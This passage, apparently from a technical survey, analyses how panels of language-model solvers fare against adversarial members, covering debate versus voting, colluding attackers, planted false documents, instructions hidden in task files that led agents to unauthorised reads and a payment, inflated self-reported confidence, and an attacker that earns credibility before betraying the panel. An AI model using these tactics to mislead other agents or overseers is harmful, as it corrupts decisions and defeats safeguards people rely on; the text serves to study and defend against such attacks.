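The rule for ending a debate can matter as much as whether the debate takes place. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three copies of Llama 3 8B played different experts and discussed questions from six benchmarks. Under the voting rules, the experts discussed for at least three rounds and then voted on the proposed solutions. Under the consensus rules, they continued until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. The table compares the average scores with those of a single model that reasoned before answering.

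| Benchmark | Single model | Debate, then vote | Debate until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, and they count SQuAD 2.0 as a reasoning task. On knowledge tasks, consensus scores 2.8 points higher than voting on average, which is about as large as the variation between runs, although the gap on MMLU-Pro is 4.9 points. On reasoning tasks, voting scores 13.2 points higher on average, but nearly all of that comes from MuSR and SQuAD 2.0. On StrategyQA the difference is 0.2 points.

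The voting average excludes approval voting, which let each expert support any number of solutions. Approval voting produced no decision in 59 per cent of cases, often because the experts approved every solution. A rule that lets sycophantic participants avoid choosing can therefore prevent the panel from reaching a decision, even if nobody intends it.

The comparison with a single model cannot separate the benefit of discussion from that of having three votes. Other results in the same study suggest that independence helped. On StrategyQA, adding experts tended to raise accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower it. Performance improved by up to 3.3 per cent when every expert drafted a solution before seeing the others' solutions, and by up to 7.4 per cent with a method that restricted communication between experts.

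Exchange may be more useful when a panel is too small to vote. Two solvers that disagree can only tie, but discussion gives them a way to settle on an answer. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) had pairs of models infer unstated product features, such as the length of a garment, from a picture and a short text. With two copies of GPT-4o, performance rose by 0.2 to 3 per cent, depending on the type of product, and stopped improving after the first one or two rounds. Many pairs agreed on a wrong answer, possibly because models tend to prefer the other solver's advice to their own first judgement.

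Some designs try to create conditions in which debate should help. Zhu and colleagues generate extra first answers and keep a set with as many different answers as possible, so that the correct one is more likely to be included. They also train the models to state their confidence accurately and to consider the confidence of others. They report that these methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks. However, selecting for variety can weaken the defence by discarding a clear majority before the debate begins. If eight of ten answers are 408 and the other two are 308 and 418, a varied selection of three contains one of each.

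Yoa and colleagues instead let one solver lead and consult another only when the probabilities behind its answer suggest low confidence. They report accuracy similar to that of a full debate, with little more computation than a single model uses. But the leader decides every result, so the panel is no longer protected if the leader is corrupted.

A builder can keep the benefits of separate voting by always saving the solvers' first answers. On questions with known answers, the builder can then compare three votes: one on the first answers, one after each solver reconsiders alone, and one after the solvers exchange answers. If exchange doesn't beat reconsidering alone, there is little reason to use it. If it does, one round of exchange, only when the vote is close, is probably enough, and the builder can check the saved answers to see whether the discussion changed the result.

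### Paying solvers for agreement

Solvers can influence one another without seeing any answers if the builder rewards them for matching the majority. Suppose a solver receives one unit of reward whenever its vote agrees with the result. It works out 408 but believes, with probability 0.6, that most of the others will drop the carry and return 308. If its own vote is unlikely to decide the result, it expects a reward of 0.6 for voting for 308 and 0.4 for voting for 408. The reward therefore gives a solver that knows the correct answer a strategic reason to vote for the one it expects to be popular. For a language model, this reward could be given during training.

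*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies this problem for disputes with two possible outcomes. Kleros, a real system, pays jurors in a similar way because nobody can check afterwards whether a verdict was correct. In the paper's model, jurors care only about their payment minus the cost of their effort. A juror who makes no effort is no more accurate than a coin toss. More effort makes well-informed jurors more accurate and misinformed jurors less accurate, and jurors don't know which kind they are.

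Let *Q* be the extra payment that a juror expects from voting for the correct outcome instead of the wrong one. In one of their examples, a well-informed juror who makes an effort *λ* is right with probability *x* = 1 − ½e^(−*λ*). Each further unit of effort then raises this probability at a rate of 1 − *x*. The juror keeps working until the gain from more effort equals its cost, which happens when

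$$Q=\frac{1}{1-x}.$$

*Q* must be five times the cost of a unit of effort for jurors to be right 80 per cent of the time, ten times for 90 per cent, and a hundred times for 99 per cent.

Large payments still cannot guarantee a correct verdict. If all the other jurors vote at random, both outcomes are equally likely to win, so a juror gains nothing by studying the case. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that under any such payment scheme, it is stable for nobody to make an effort, because no juror can gain by being the only one to change. They also prove that any stable situation remains stable if all the jurors reverse their votes. Each juror agrees with as many others as before and earns the same, but the wrong outcome now wins as often as the correct one did.

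Payments can still work if verdicts tend to match jurors' own opinions. In Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's model, jurors who see such a match in past verdicts vote as they believe. They show how to calculate the cheapest payments that make a given level of accuracy stable. In their simulations, suitable payments led to correct verdicts when most jurors were well informed.

On verifiable tasks, a simpler option is to reward correct answers instead of agreement. Checking every answer may cost too much, but a builder can mix in questions with known answers and base payments on those. As long as solvers can't tell which questions determine their pay, their best strategy is to answer every question correctly.

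## Attackers among solvers that exchange answers

Suppose four honest solvers compute 17 × 24 as 408, and a fifth solver is an attacker that wants the panel to return 308. If the solvers answer separately, the attacker loses four to one. If they read one another's answers and vote again, the attacker can argue for 308 and needs to persuade only two of the four to win three to two.

When solvers answer separately before a vote, an attacker can do harm only with its own vote. In a debate, it can also persuade honest solvers to change their votes.

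### What persuasion adds to one bad vote

In the earlier two-answer example, with honest solvers at 0.8, replacing one of five solvers with an attacker that always votes wrong lowered the panel's accuracy from 0.942 to 0.819. If the attacker also persuades each correct solver to switch to the wrong answer with probability *v*, and no solver corrects a mistake during the exchange, each honest solver votes correctly with probability 0.8(1 − *v*). The majority is correct only if at least three of the four honest solvers vote correctly.

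| Chance of persuading a correct solver | Accuracy of each honest solver | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.819 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.687 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.545 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.407 |

Two attackers that can only vote lower the panel's accuracy to 0.512. A single attacker does about as much harm if it persuades just over one in five of the correct solvers.

A builder can separately measure the harm done by an attacker's vote and by its arguments, using questions with known answers. The builder runs one panel with an attacker and one without, and each panel votes before and after its solvers exchange answers. The difference in accuracy between the two panels before the exchange is the harm done by the attacker's vote. The harm done by its arguments is the accuracy the attacked panel loses during the exchange, minus any the honest panel loses. The honest panel's loss is subtracted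 because sycophantic solvers can abandon correct answers even when nobody is attacking.

An early study, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), placed one adversary in debates among three language models. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In one of the experiments, all three solvers were copies of Qwen 1.5 Chat 14B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the adversary present.

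| Benchmark | Honest solvers, first answers | Vote on first answers | Honest solvers, third answers | Vote on third answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.6 | 59.0 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.2 | 41.6 | 38.5 | 32.4 |
| MedMCQA | 38.0 | 28.6 | 23.6 | 16.8 |

On MMLU, the majority vote's accuracy fell 23 points between the solvers' first and third answers. The adversary was nearly always wrong from the start, so the drop came almost entirely from honest solvers changing their answers. Some of them might also have done so in a debate without an adversary.

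### Harmful revision and the flip rate

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* examines how honest solvers change their answers when an attacker joins the debate. Its panels have three solvers, which each give a first answer and then revise it four times. The study uses two measures:

- The *harmful-revision rate* is the share of honest solvers' answer changes that end in a wrong answer. A change from one wrong answer to another counts as harmful. The study measures this at the first revision.
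- The *flip rate* covers only the questions on which every honest solver starts with the correct answer. It is the share of these on which at least one honest solver is wrong at the end.

The main experiment used 262 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, repeated three times. Two of the three solvers were always honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B. The third was another copy of Llama, an honest gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), or a gpt-oss-120b acting as the attacker. The table describes the two honest Llama solvers.

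| Third solver | Answers changed at first revision | Harmful-revision rate | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| Attacking gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 43.7% | 21.8% |

The honest outsider made the Llama solvers change their answers more than three times as often, and most of the changes were now corrections. Part of this benefit may come from gpt-oss-120b's ability rather than its different family, since it appears to be much better at these problems than Llama. The experiment had no equally strong Llama solver for comparison.

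The study describes the attacker's damage mainly as the loss of this benefit, because the harmful-revision rate with the attacker, 90.0 per cent, is barely worse than the 89.1 per cent for three ordinary Llama solvers. The attacker also did direct harm, as the other columns show. Harmful changes rose from 11.0 to 39.8 per cent of all answers that could have changed, and the honest solvers' final accuracy was about half that of the ordinary panel.

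This affects the advice a builder might take from the study. Adding an outside solver does more harm than good if it is too likely to be an attacker, and the study calculates that threshold. For Llama, the threshold is 98.4 per cent using the harmful-revision rate, which suggests that almost any outsider is worth the risk, but about 59 per cent using final accuracy. An honest outsider raised final accuracy by 29.3 points and an attacking one lowered it by 20.0, so the second threshold is 29.3/(29.3 + 20.0).

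For panels of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the study's threshold is 76.5 per cent, while the threshold based on final accuracy is about 34 per cent. Both accuracy thresholds exclude the attacker's own vote, so the safe level for a panel that ends with a vote is probably even lower.

### An honest outsider in a panel with an attacker

The same study also started from three copies of one model, turned one into an attacker, and then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the flip rate. SciBench is a set of university-level science problems.

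| Model and benchmark | Three honest copies | Two honest copies, one attacker | One honest copy, one attacker, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The outsider lowered the flip rate in all three settings. But the fall from 30.8 to 6.1 per cent overstates how well it protected the remaining Llama, because the outsider is itself one of the two honest solvers counted and is stronger than the Llama it replaced. The replacement also changed the set of questions that both honest solvers got right at the start.

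For Llama, the attacker more than doubled the flip rate, but the harmful-revision rate fell slightly, from 89.1 to 87.2 per cent. The two measures moved in different directions because honest solvers changed their answers more often, in 38.5 per cent of cases instead of 21.8 per cent. Suppose that out of 100 answers, an honest panel changes 20, of which 18 end up wrong, and an attacked panel changes 40, of which 36 end up wrong. The harmful-revision rate is 90 per cent in both panels, but the attacked panel makes twice as many harmful changes.

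Weak solvers seldom reach a correct answer when they change their minds, so the share of their changes that end in a wrong answer has little room to rise. A builder should therefore look at how many correct answers the panel loses as well as the quality of the changes.

With GPT-4.1 on MATH, the attacker made almost no overall difference. In 78 cases, the honest solvers' final answers were right without the attacker but wrong with it, and the reverse happened in another 78. The study suggests the attacker sometimes misled honest solvers and sometimes kept them from revising a correct answer too much. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce such an even split.

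The quality of the attacker's argument had no clear effect in this setting. With 100 questions at each of four levels of argument quality, the flip rate was 7.5 per cent when the attacker gave only a wrong answer and 10.0 per cent when it added an elaborate false derivation. The rates at the two intermediate levels were lower than both. But Hao and colleagues found that false explanations made GPT-4o much more likely to adopt a wrong answer. The difference may arise because a solver can check a false mathematical derivation by redoing the calculation, but the samples are also small.

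### Three colluders in a panel of five

Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of attack in *MADBench*, using 356 tasks and 3,958 test cases. Most experiments used five copies of GPT-4o, which answered, read one another's responses and revised once. A sixth copy then read the revised responses and chose the result, so the outcome was not decided by a vote.

An experiment on 100 factual questions compared attackers that all argued for one wrong answer with attackers that each chose their own wrong answer. The first two result columns give the share of originally correct results that became wrong under attack. The last two give the share of initially correct honest solvers that switched to a wrong answer.

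| Attackers among five | Results changed, one shared answer | Results changed, separate answers | Honest solvers switched, one shared answer | Honest solvers switched, separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% | 2.14% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% | 0.75% | 1.42% |
| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% | 3.26% | 0.00% |

These percentages come from small samples, because GPT-4o answered only about half of the questions correctly without an attack. For example, 28.30 per cent is 15 results out of 53, which is compatible with a true rate from about 18 to 42 per cent. A single attacker has nobody to collude with, so the gap between 14.81 and 7.55 per cent in the first row must come from chance or from differences in the attackers' instructions. Even when the three attackers had aims other than changing the results, such as making the debate more expensive, between 1.89 and 3.77 per cent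 of correct results became wrong.

Three colluders who always agree on the same wrong answer would win every majority vote among five solvers. They therefore succeeded only 28.30 per cent of the time because a model made the final decision, although Liu and colleagues did not run a majority vote for comparison. In a related test, they planted false documents in the databases of three solvers, which then named John Clarke as a winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The other two correctly named John Clauser. A majority vote would have chosen Clarke by three to two, but the deciding model compared the evidence and chose Clauser.

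The 3.26 per cent figure needs a different explanation because it describes the honest solvers before the final decision. One possibility is that they could search their own documents again before revising, so they didn't have to rely only on the other solvers' responses.

The 3.26 per cent figure also understates the attackers' influence if it counts only switches to a wrong answer and leaves out honest solvers who withdraw a correct one. In one example, two honest solvers correctly named *Avatar* as the highest-grossing film, while three colluders named *Avengers: Endgame*. After the exchange, neither honest solver accepted the false answer, but one called the evidence inconclusive and the other called the question ambiguous. The deciding model then followed the three colluders.

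More rounds of revision did not help the honest solvers recover. The colluders changed 28.30 per cent of results after one round, 26.92 per cent after two and 33.33 per cent after three. Newer models resisted much better. With three colluders, the rate was 6.90 per cent when every solver and the deciding model were GPT-5, and 3.28 per cent when they were GPT-6 Astra. Because the solvers and the deciding model changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

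With a deciding model, the panel may still answer correctly when most of its solvers are corrupted, but an attacker also has a more valuable target. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the deciding model, it changed every correct result to a wrong one, whatever the five solvers had answered.

*Mixture of agents* is another design without a final vote. Several models answer a question, further models read those answers and write improved ones, and a last model combines them. An attacker in the earlier stages can do harm only through what the later models read. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied deception in such systems in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) report in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that the study found a single deceptive agent is enough to cancel the improvement from the mixture.

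### Actions that a vote does not cover

Solvers that can open files or use other tools may do harm before anyone chooses an answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on 56 office, travel and banking tasks, each with a list of the files the solvers could read and the changes they could make. They hid an attacker's instruction in a file the task required, so every solver could come across it.

When the hidden instruction asked for an unauthorised read, the debating panel took an unauthorised action in 96.4 per cent of tasks. This was 1.93 times the rate for a single solver, implying a single-solver rate of about 50 per cent. The increase could arise without solvers persuading one another. If each of five solvers independently takes an unauthorised action half the time, at least one will do so in 97 per cent of tasks. Majority voting can protect an answer because the other solvers can outvote a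 bad one, but a single unauthorised read is enough to expose a file.

In another case, the attack succeeded because the solvers exchanged answers. The task was to update an address, and the hidden instruction asked the solvers to read an old bill containing a request to pay 98.70. At first, two of the five solvers recommended paying. After one exchange, all five did, and the deciding model sent the money. A single solver given the same task read the bill but did not pay.

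A vote on the first responses would have rejected the payment by three to two. Liu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the danger, so it does not show how often debate has this effect. Still, a builder can have solvers propose actions separately and count the proposals before carrying any out. Counting would not undo an unauthorised read, so the solvers' access to files needs its own limits.

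Debate did better when the attacker only needed the answer to be wrong. False documents in the databases of three of the five solvers changed 60.4 per cent of the panel's correct results, about three quarters of the rate for a single solver with the same documents. This comparison favoured the panel, because the other two solvers still had clean databases.

### Two studies of Byzantine agents

Two studies of language models with Byzantine participants seem to contradict each other. Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) that groups of seven models performed well even when six of them were malicious. Berdoz and colleagues found that one malicious member could stop a group from agreeing.

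Zheng and colleagues tested seven ways of connecting the models on ten GSM8K questions. The groups answered seven to nine questions correctly, and nine when every model could read every other. They appear to have tolerated far more faulty members than the 3*f* + 1 bound allows, which is only two among seven.

However, the six "malicious" models were noisy participants rather than attackers. They were copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ordinary instructions to solve the problem, and the one honest model was the stronger GPT-4o mini. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that weaker models tend to get wrong, but on average 63 to 71 per cent of the seven models still answered correctly before any exchange, so correct answers usually outnumbered wrong ones. Even if the honest model was always right, the other six must have been right at least 57 per cent of the time.

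In a second, more demanding experiment, Zheng and colleagues picked questions that one version of Llama answered correctly and an older version got wrong, and again gave the older version six of the seven seats. They trained a program to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right, and chose the answer with the highest average estimate. The groups answered all ten questions correctly. This is a promising way to detect honest mistakes, but it requires access to every model's internal activity, and an attacker who controls a solver could falsify its readings.

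Berdoz and colleagues used models instructed to disrupt the group. Each honest participant began with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of these numbers. Success required all the honest participants to hold the same number and at least two thirds of the whole group to vote to stop. The malicious participants could propose any number and give any reason for it, but had to send the same message to everyone.

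Agreement was unreliable even without an attacker. Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs with only honest participants succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Warning Qwen3-14B that malicious participants might be present, when none were, lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

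Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious participants to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number. They report that success collapsed with even one malicious participant. Most failures were timeouts, and the attackers rarely got the group to settle on an invalid result.

The studies therefore differ in three ways that all favour the earlier one. Its supposed attackers were trying to help. Its questions had correct answers that each model could check by calculation, whereas no number in the agreement game is better than another, so an honest participant cannot test a proposal. The earlier study also required only that the group's chosen answer be correct, while the agreement game fails if one honest participant refuses to agree or if an attacker delays the group long enough.

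For a voting panel, the main lesson of the second study is that it is risky to make the solvers reach agreement themselves. A program that collects and counts separate answers can finish even if the honest solvers disagree, and an attacker can't delay it by prolonging the discussion.

### Whether a checkable answer is enough

The comparison does not show whether real attackers would succeed on questions with checkable answers. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, using Zheng and colleagues' exchange method. Each solver adopts another's answer if that answer has higher stated confidence, and the group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence. Lee and colleagues added attackers that gave answers from a weaker model and always claimed full confidence.

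They compared this with their own method, in which each solver scores the answers it receives instead of trusting the confidence that comes with them. The solver discards up to three answers that score lower than its own, revises its answer using the rest, and repeats this for six rounds. The table shows how the accuracy of the strong honest solvers changed when every solver could read every other solver's answers. HMMT is a mathematics competition.

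| Panel of seven | Benchmark | Trusting stated confidence | Scoring answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o mini, two weaker honest solvers, one attacker | MATH | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| Four GPT-5, two weaker honest solvers, one attacker | Commonsense questions | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| Four GPT-5.6 Sol, three attackers | HMMT | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

All these questions have known answers, yet accuracy fell sharply when solvers deferred to stated confidence, so the type of task alone cannot explain the good results of Zheng and colleagues. A checkable answer helps only if the solvers check it, which depends on their ability. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident solver may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They tested only one kind of attack, so an attacker that writes answers designed to pass the other solvers' checks might do better.

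In the HMMT experiment, the four honest solvers were right on every problem before the exchange, and the three attackers were always wrong. A plain vote on those first answers would therefore have been correct every time, by four votes to three. After the exchange, the panel's majority was correct on 93 per cent of problems with the more careful method and on 10 per cent with the other.

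## Weighting or overruling votes

A plain count gives the weakest solver on a panel as much say as the strongest. A builder who knows which solvers are better can give their votes more weight, or can let another procedure overrule the vote when the result looks wrong. Either change can raise accuracy, but both give some participants more influence than one vote, and an attacker can try to gain that influence.

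### The log-odds rule

When a question has two possible answers, there is an exact formula for how heavy each vote should be. Suppose that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that the solvers err independently, and that solver *i* is right with a known probability *p*ᵢ. Each vote for 408 multiplies the odds that 408 is correct by *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), and each vote for 308 divides them by the same kind of factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the likelier answer is the one whose votes have the larger total weight, with

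$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman in 1984, published a rule that gives each solver's vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the solver is right. A solver that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. An accuracy of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41, 0.9 gives 2.20, and 0.99 gives 4.60. A solver that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts in favour of the other answer.

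In a panel of one solver with accuracy 0.9 and four with accuracy 0.7, the strong solver has a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.85 each, so the strong solver and one other outweigh the remaining three. The table shows the probability of a correct result, first with an honest panel and then with an attacker who makes the strong solver always wrong while the weights stay the same.

| Method | All honest | Strong solver corrupted |
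|---|---|---|
| Strong solver alone | 0.900 | 0 |
| Plain majority vote | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.917 | 0.240 |

The weights raise accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in the honest panel and lower it by 41 under attack. Capping the strong solver's weight doesn't avoid this trade-off. If it counts for less than two ordinary votes, three ordinary solvers still outvote it and one ally, so the result always matches a plain count. If it counts for more than two, the weighting improves accuracy in the honest panel but also gives an attacker more influence.

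Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to questions with *K* answers, where the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). They prove that no other way of combining the votes is more accurate if the solvers err independently and shuffling the options has made every wrong answer equally likely. When all solvers are equally accurate, the weights are equal and an ordinary majority vote is best.

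### Accuracy that solvers report themselves

The rule requires each solver's accuracy, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the solver. Suppose eleven solvers truthfully report an accuracy of 0.6, and a twelfth, which is always wrong, claims 0.99. The eleven have a combined weight of 11 × 0.405 = 4.46, and the twelfth has 4.60, so it wins even when all the others agree on a different answer. A claim of 0.999 would outweigh seventeen solvers with an accuracy of 0.6, and a claim of certainty would outweigh any number of them, because the weight has no upper limit.

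With equal votes, the eleven honest solvers alone would be right 75 per cent of the time on a two-answer question. Adding the liar lowers this to 64 per cent if a coin toss settles ties. With self-reported weights, the panel is never right. Equal votes protect a panel against confidently wrong participants because stating high confidence gives their votes no extra weight. The solvers in Lee and colleagues' experiments lost this protection when they adopted the answer with the highest stated confidence.

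Self-reported confidence can mislead even when nobody is lying. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) asked a model, Qwen3-1.7B, how likely its answers were to be correct. When a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The quarter of answers with the highest stated confidence were right 32.1 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for all answers. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters and its words were sampled with unusual randomness, so larger models may judge their own answers better.

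Agreement between repeated runs was a better guide. Sakai and colleagues divided the runs into groups of eight and measured how much the runs in each group agreed. The quarter of groups that agreed most were right 58.6 per cent of the time. An attacker can fake this measure too, since a corrupted solver that returns 308 on every run gets a perfect agreement score.

### Credibility learned from past answers

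A builder can instead set weights from each solver's record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every solver a credibility score between 0 and 1, which starts at a default such as 0.5. After each question, the system updates it:

1. The solvers answer, in most versions after reading some of one another's messages.
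2. A trusted coordinating model reads the answers and the current scores, and writes the team's answer.
3. A judge, which is another language model, gives the team's answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1.
4. The judge estimates each solver's contribution *c* to that answer.
5. The system multiplies the solver's score by 1 + *ηcr*, where *η* sets the speed of learning.

When solvers don't communicate, the system can replace the estimate in step 4 with the Shapley value. A solver's Shapley value is the average change in reward when its answer is added to the pool, taken over every possible order of adding the solvers' answers one at a time. The number of orders grows too quickly for this to be practical in large teams.

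The method can recover from a corrupted majority because wrong results reduce the scores of the solvers that caused them. Suppose three attackers and two honest solvers start with scores of 0.5, which serve as their voting weights. At first the attackers win by 1.5 to 1.0. If *η* is 0.1 and the judge blames the attackers equally, each wrong result lowers their scores by about 3.3 per cent. After twelve wrong results, their combined weight falls below 1.0 and the honest solvers win the vote. This recovery requires the judge to recognise those twelve results as wrong.

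Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of two honest solvers and three adversaries told to introduce subtle errors. All five were copies of one small model, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when six random pairs of solvers could exchange messages, and the gain over the same coordinator without the scores. The second benchmark is the mathematics and statistics part of MMLU.

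| Model | GSM8K | Gain | MMLU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5 | 8 | 35.5 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.0 | 6 | 21.0 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.5 | 10.5 | 43.0 | 25.5 |

Credibility scoring looks better when compared with a coordinator that has no credibility scores than when compared with a majority vote. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring, a result Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to mistakes in judging contributions to mathematical reasoning. On MMLU, credibility scoring came first and majority voting second.

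Majority voting did well even with three adversaries among five solvers, which suggests that these adversaries were fairly weak. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that some of them switched to the correct answer after the exchange. The experiments show that credibility scores help against solvers told to make mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the scores would help against three determined colluders. When Llama solvers worked separately, the setup closest to an ordinary panel, the scores added only 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2 on MMLU.

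The system needs a competent judge for every question. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent. On 50 programming tasks, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, teams with credibility scores solved 12 to 16 per cent, while a single Llama solver had solved 32 per cent before any exchange. A better judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues admit that giving the task to the judge might then be more effective.

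On verifiable tasks, a check against known answers can replace the judge. If it is practical to check every answer, the builder can discard the wrong ones and hardly needs weights. Learned weights are more useful when the builder can check only some questions, or learns the correct answers later.

### An attacker that behaves well at first

Every method based on past performance assumes that a solver will keep behaving as it has. A strategic participant can answer correctly until its weight is high, then vote for a wrong answer on a question that matters. Ebrahimi and colleagues' main experiments do not include this attack, but their update rule shows how it would work.

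If all five solvers behave well and the judge credits them equally, their scores rise together and the attacker gains no advantage. The attacker can get a higher score by contributing more than the others, which is easy if it runs on a stronger model. Suppose its score reaches 1 while four honest solvers, which make more mistakes, score 0.3 each. In a weighted vote between two answers, the attacker and one mistaken honest solver have a combined weight of 1.3, against 0.9 for the other three. The panel is then right only if all four honest solvers are right. If each is right with probability 0.8, the panel is right 41 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent under equal votes.

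The attacker is penalised only after its wrong result has done damage. With *η* = 0.1, it loses at most 10 per cent of its score for a wrong result, and six correct results that add 2 per cent each make up the loss. The honest solvers' scores also rise over those six questions, which reduces the attacker's lead, but the attacker could spoil several results before they caught up. An attacker that needs only one wrong result, such as approval for a single payment, has no reason to care about its later score.

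A larger *η* reduces an attacker's weight faster once it betrays the panel, but it also reduces honest solvers' weights more when they make mistakes. Mixing in secret test questions doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker answers them all correctly while it waits to attack. A cap on weights is the most dependable limit, but in a panel like this one, a cap low enough to stop one attacker from winning with the help of one honest error also removes the benefit of weighting.

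### Weights without known answers

Ai and colleagues try to set solvers' weights when the builder has no questions with known answers. They use how often solvers agree with one another, which the builder can measure by running them all on the same large set of questions. Solvers that are usually right agree often because they reach the same correct answers, while weak solvers agree mostly by chance.

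Their *Optimal Weight* rule is the log-odds rule with *K* answers. One version estimates the solver accuracies that best explain the observed pattern of agreement. Another treats the results of a second rule, *Inverse Surprising Popularity*, as correct and measures each solver's accuracy against them. That rule compares the votes an answer received with the votes expected if the other solvers had answered differently.

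In their small example, solvers A and B are always right, while C and D toss a coin between two answers. Suppose A and B vote for 408, and C and D vote for 308. A majority vote is tied. The rule predicts each solver's vote from the opposite of what the others answered:

- If B had answered 308, A would never have answered 408, because the two always agree. The opposite answers from C and D say nothing about A, so each gives a probability of one half. The average is (0 + ½ + ½)/3 = ⅓.
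- By the same calculation, the expected vote from B is also ⅓.
- C and D vote at random, so each contributes ½ whatever the others do.

The expected number of votes is therefore 1⅔ for 408 and 2⅓ for 308. Each received two, so 408 did better than expected and wins. Over all possible coin tosses, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 7 times in 8, while Inverse Surprising Popularity is always right.

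The gains on real questions were smaller. Ai and colleagues combined four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4) on MMLU. A majority vote scored 89.32 per cent, Inverse Surprising Popularity 90.01 and Optimal Weight with estimated accuracies 90.37. The best single model scored 91.02, but a builder without known answers would not know which model that was. Adding a weaker model from each of the four families lowered the majority vote to 87.19 per cent and Optimal Weight to about 88.5, so the weights gave some protection against unskilled members.

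The rule would give no protection against two solvers that always give the same wrong answer. If A and B in the example were always wrong instead of always right, they would still agree with each other every time and C and D would still look random, so the rule would always return the wrong answer. A majority vote would be right 1 time in 8. Ai and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that every solver does no worse than guessing, but a deliberate attacker breaks that assumption, and their main experiments had no attackers. A few questions with known answers would expose this pair, but not a pair that answers correctly until it attacks.

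### Scoring answers with a geometric median

A panel can also judge each answer on its merits instead of weighting the solvers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system in which one group of models answers the question and another scores every answer. Each evaluator gives five scores from 0 to 20, covering faults such as invented facts, faulty logic and failure to follow the question. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

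A corrupted evaluator can give the attacker's answer full marks and every honest answer zero. To limit the damage, the system combines the evaluators' score lists *v*₁ to *v*ₙ by their geometric median, which is the point *z* that minimises the total distance

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert z-v_k\rVert .$$

With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. An extreme score cannot shift it as far as it can shift an average, because moving a list of scores further away hardly changes that list's influence on the result.

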